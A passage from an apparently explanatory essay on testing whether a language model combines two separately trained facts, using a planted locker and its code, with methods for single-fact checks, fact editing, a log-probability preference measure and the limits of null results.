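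The model may also have learned one of the two facts and then forgotten it. Asking the single-fact questions at several checkpoints would reveal this. If recall of the lockers peaks early and recall of the codes peaks late, the model may never know both well enough at the same time to combine them.

Training settings can hide integration even when recall is good. Feng and colleagues often found that models could combine a fine-tuned fact with an older one only at certain learning rates, and they ran their main experiments at the rates that worked most reliably. The models also failed to learn how to draw such conclusions when every new fact came after its implications in the training data. Feng and colleagues think a model learns to use facts by training on the consequences of facts it already knows. An auditor who adds practice chains about other people should therefore plant the single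 facts before the joint answers.

Finally, the question may be too hard even when the model has both documents in its prompt. The auditor can check this by putting the two sentences in the prompt, mixed with sentences about other people's lockers. If the model still can't answer, a low score after training doesn't show that it failed to integrate what it had learned.

### The order of the questions

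The auditor should first test each fact separately by asking "Which locker is Mara Venn's?" and "What is the blue locker's code?" The auditor should then ask for Mara's code, first with a direct answer and then with a chain of thought. In the last test, the prompt includes both documents. Each question needs a new conversation, because otherwise the model could use "blue" from one of its earlier answers.

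For the direct answer, the auditor should turn off any hidden reasoning and let the model output only the four digits. For the chain of thought, recording each step helps. Prato and colleagues checked separately whether a model named the right articles, whether it reproduced their contents and whether its final answer was correct. On one set of questions, Llama 3.1 8B, trained without packing, named the right articles 92% of the time but got the contents wrong in about half of them, yet it still answered 67% of the questions correctly. A correct final answer is therefore weak evidence that the written steps were right. In the locker test, the auditor should count how often the model names the right locker, gives that locker's code and repeats the code as its answer.

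When the documents are in the prompt, the auditor should give the blue locker a different code from the one used in training, such as 2096 instead of 4831. If the model answers 2096, the code came from the prompt, and if it answers 4831, the code came from training.

In this table, "yes" means that the model clearly beats guessing in the separate-documents group, and the groups with one half or neither stay at the level of guessing:

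| Both single facts | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Documents in the prompt | What the pattern supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | The model integrates the documents without writing out any steps |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes | The model integrates them only when it can write out the steps |
| Yes | No | No | Yes | The model knows both facts and can combine facts it reads, but these tests found no integration from training |
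| Yes | No | No | No | The task is too hard, so the test says little about integration |
| No | No | No | Yes | The model didn't learn enough for the joint question to be a fair test |
| No | Yes | Yes or no | Yes | Something may have leaked, or the single-fact questions may be badly worded |

If the model knows both facts but can't answer directly, the auditor can find out which lookup is failing by supplying only one fact in the prompt. Given "Mara's locker is blue", the model only has to recall the code. Given "The blue locker's code is 2096", it only has to recall that Mara's locker is blue. If the model succeeds with the first fact but fails with the second, it probably has trouble using what it learned about Mara.

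The one-document group also helps to interpret a failure. If the model answers directly for people in that group but not for people in the separate-documents group, it can learn and express the link between a name and a code, so it probably failed because the halves were in separate documents.

### Changing a fact after training

An auditor can't tell from a correct direct answer when the model combined the facts. Evans assumes that models answer two-hop questions by combining facts during the forward pass, and an auditor could test this by changing one of the facts. Suppose a model has learned that Mara has the blue locker and that its code is 4831, and further training teaches it that the code is now 2096. If the model looks up Mara's locker and then the locker's code each time, it should now answer 2096. If the original training had already linked 4831 to Mara, the model should keep answering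 4831.

Researchers who edit facts in models use similar tests. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) describes two, using the musician Prince as an example. After an edit gives Prince a new sibling, a model asked for the profession of Prince's sibling should give the new sibling's profession. This is like giving Mara a different locker. A model asked for the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince, should give the new sibling's name. This is like giving the blue locker a new code.

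The second test is useless with some editing methods. *SUIT* (2025) compares three methods that change selected weights, using 100 edits. The methods scored between 26% and 50% on questions like the one about the sibling's profession, but all scored zero on questions like the one about the record label. Shi got a similar result with one of the three, AlphaEdit, which scored between 2% and 12% when the edited subject was the unstated bridge. AlphaEdit attaches the new fact to the subject's name, and a question about Mara's code never mentions the blue locker. If the model still answered 4831 after such an edit, that would not be evidence of a stored link.

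Ordinary fine-tuning is better at changing the second fact, but it can change other answers too. In Shi's experiments, it made 17% to 35% of the models' correct answers about unrelated facts wrong, and a model that learned one new code might give that code for everybody.

To avoid this, the auditor could shuffle the codes among 100 lockers and fine-tune the model on all the new pairings at once. Every code would then be the new code for one person and the old code for another. For each person, the auditor calculates

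preference = log₂ [p(new code | name) / p(old code | name)]

and averages it over the 100 people, before and after fine-tuning. If fine-tuning made some codes more popular for every name, the average would not change, because each code counts once as a new code and once as an old one. Suppose the old code is 16 times as probable as the new one before fine-tuning, and the new one is 8 times as probable afterward. The preference then goes from −4 to 3 bits, which is strong evidence that the answers follow the changed codes.

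Feng and colleagues provide some evidence that fine-tuning can make a new fact usable as the second step in a chain. They taught OLMo-7B facts such as that an invented person is the mayor of Tokyo, then asked for the mayor of the city that contains Sensoji, a temple in Tokyo. The right name rose in a ranking against the answers to the other test questions. The model already knew where the temple was, so this was easier than following a chain in which both facts are invented.

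If the answers don't follow the change, the model may have stored a link between each name and the old code, or it may have learned the new code in a form it can't use for this question. It may also have forgotten the old link without using the new fact, in which case the old code would become less probable but the new one would not become more probable. The auditor can compare these results with those for people whose codes the training data also stated outright. If the answers about those people follow the change just as much, the test can't distinguish a stored link from a lookup.

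The test also requires a model that answers the joint question directly, which may be rare with fully invented chains. An auditor could instead combine an invented first fact with a real second one, as in the experiment with Nadia and Scala. The auditor would then edit the first fact, for which AlphaEdit would be a reasonable choice. In Shi's tests, the model answered 46% to 53% of such questions correctly after editing with AlphaEdit and kept 93% to 99% of its other correct answers.

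### Three objections

Planted facts are unlike natural ones. A real person's locker might come up in complaints, repair requests and jokes, while Mara's appears in 64 versions of one sentence. Balesni and colleagues warn that an artificial setup can produce false failures, just as shortcuts can produce false successes. They also point out that the reversal curse appears in models trained on natural text, pretrained on synthetic text or fine-tuned on invented facts, so at least some limits found in artificial setups also apply to natural text. A positive result with planted facts is still good evidence that the model can integrate documents, but a negative result is weaker evidence that it can't. Richer documents about the lockers would make a negative result more convincing.

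One training run can't establish how other models behave. The 256 people in a group all share one set of weights, so the standard error of 0.13 bits reflects chance in the draws for this model and doesn't measure variation between models. Schwarzschild and colleagues make no general claims about absolute rates of memorization, only about trends and comparisons. Some of those trends were very consistent. For example, placing canaries late in training had an effect in the same direction in all four of their vision-language models and with every random seed. An auditor could likewise repeat the locker experiment on several small models to see whether the difference between groups keeps its direction. A single well-controlled run may be enough for a developer who wants to know only about the model being tested.

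The objection about null results is the hardest to answer. Schwarzschild and colleagues acknowledge that other prompts or decoding methods might recover codes their tests missed, and leave open how later reinforcement learning would affect their results. Wei and colleagues similarly describe their basic tests as lower bounds on what a model has memorized. Shi's results suggest that later training could also teach a model to use facts it already holds.

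A null result has limited precision, even for the prompts it covers. Suppose the separate-documents group scores only 0.05 bits above the better of the two single-half groups. At 95% confidence, the true difference could be as high as about 0.3 bits. Fully linking one person to the right code adds about 6.6 bits to that person's score, so a difference of 0.3 bits could mean the model linked about 12 of the 256 people to their codes.

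The auditor can strengthen a null result by trying to help the model combine the facts, for example by fine-tuning it on practice chains about other people, using different prompts, and allowing longer chains of thought. If the score still stays at chance, integration is at least not easy to elicit. But Mara's code isn't safe if the model answers both single-fact questions, because a user can ask which locker is hers and then ask for that locker's code.
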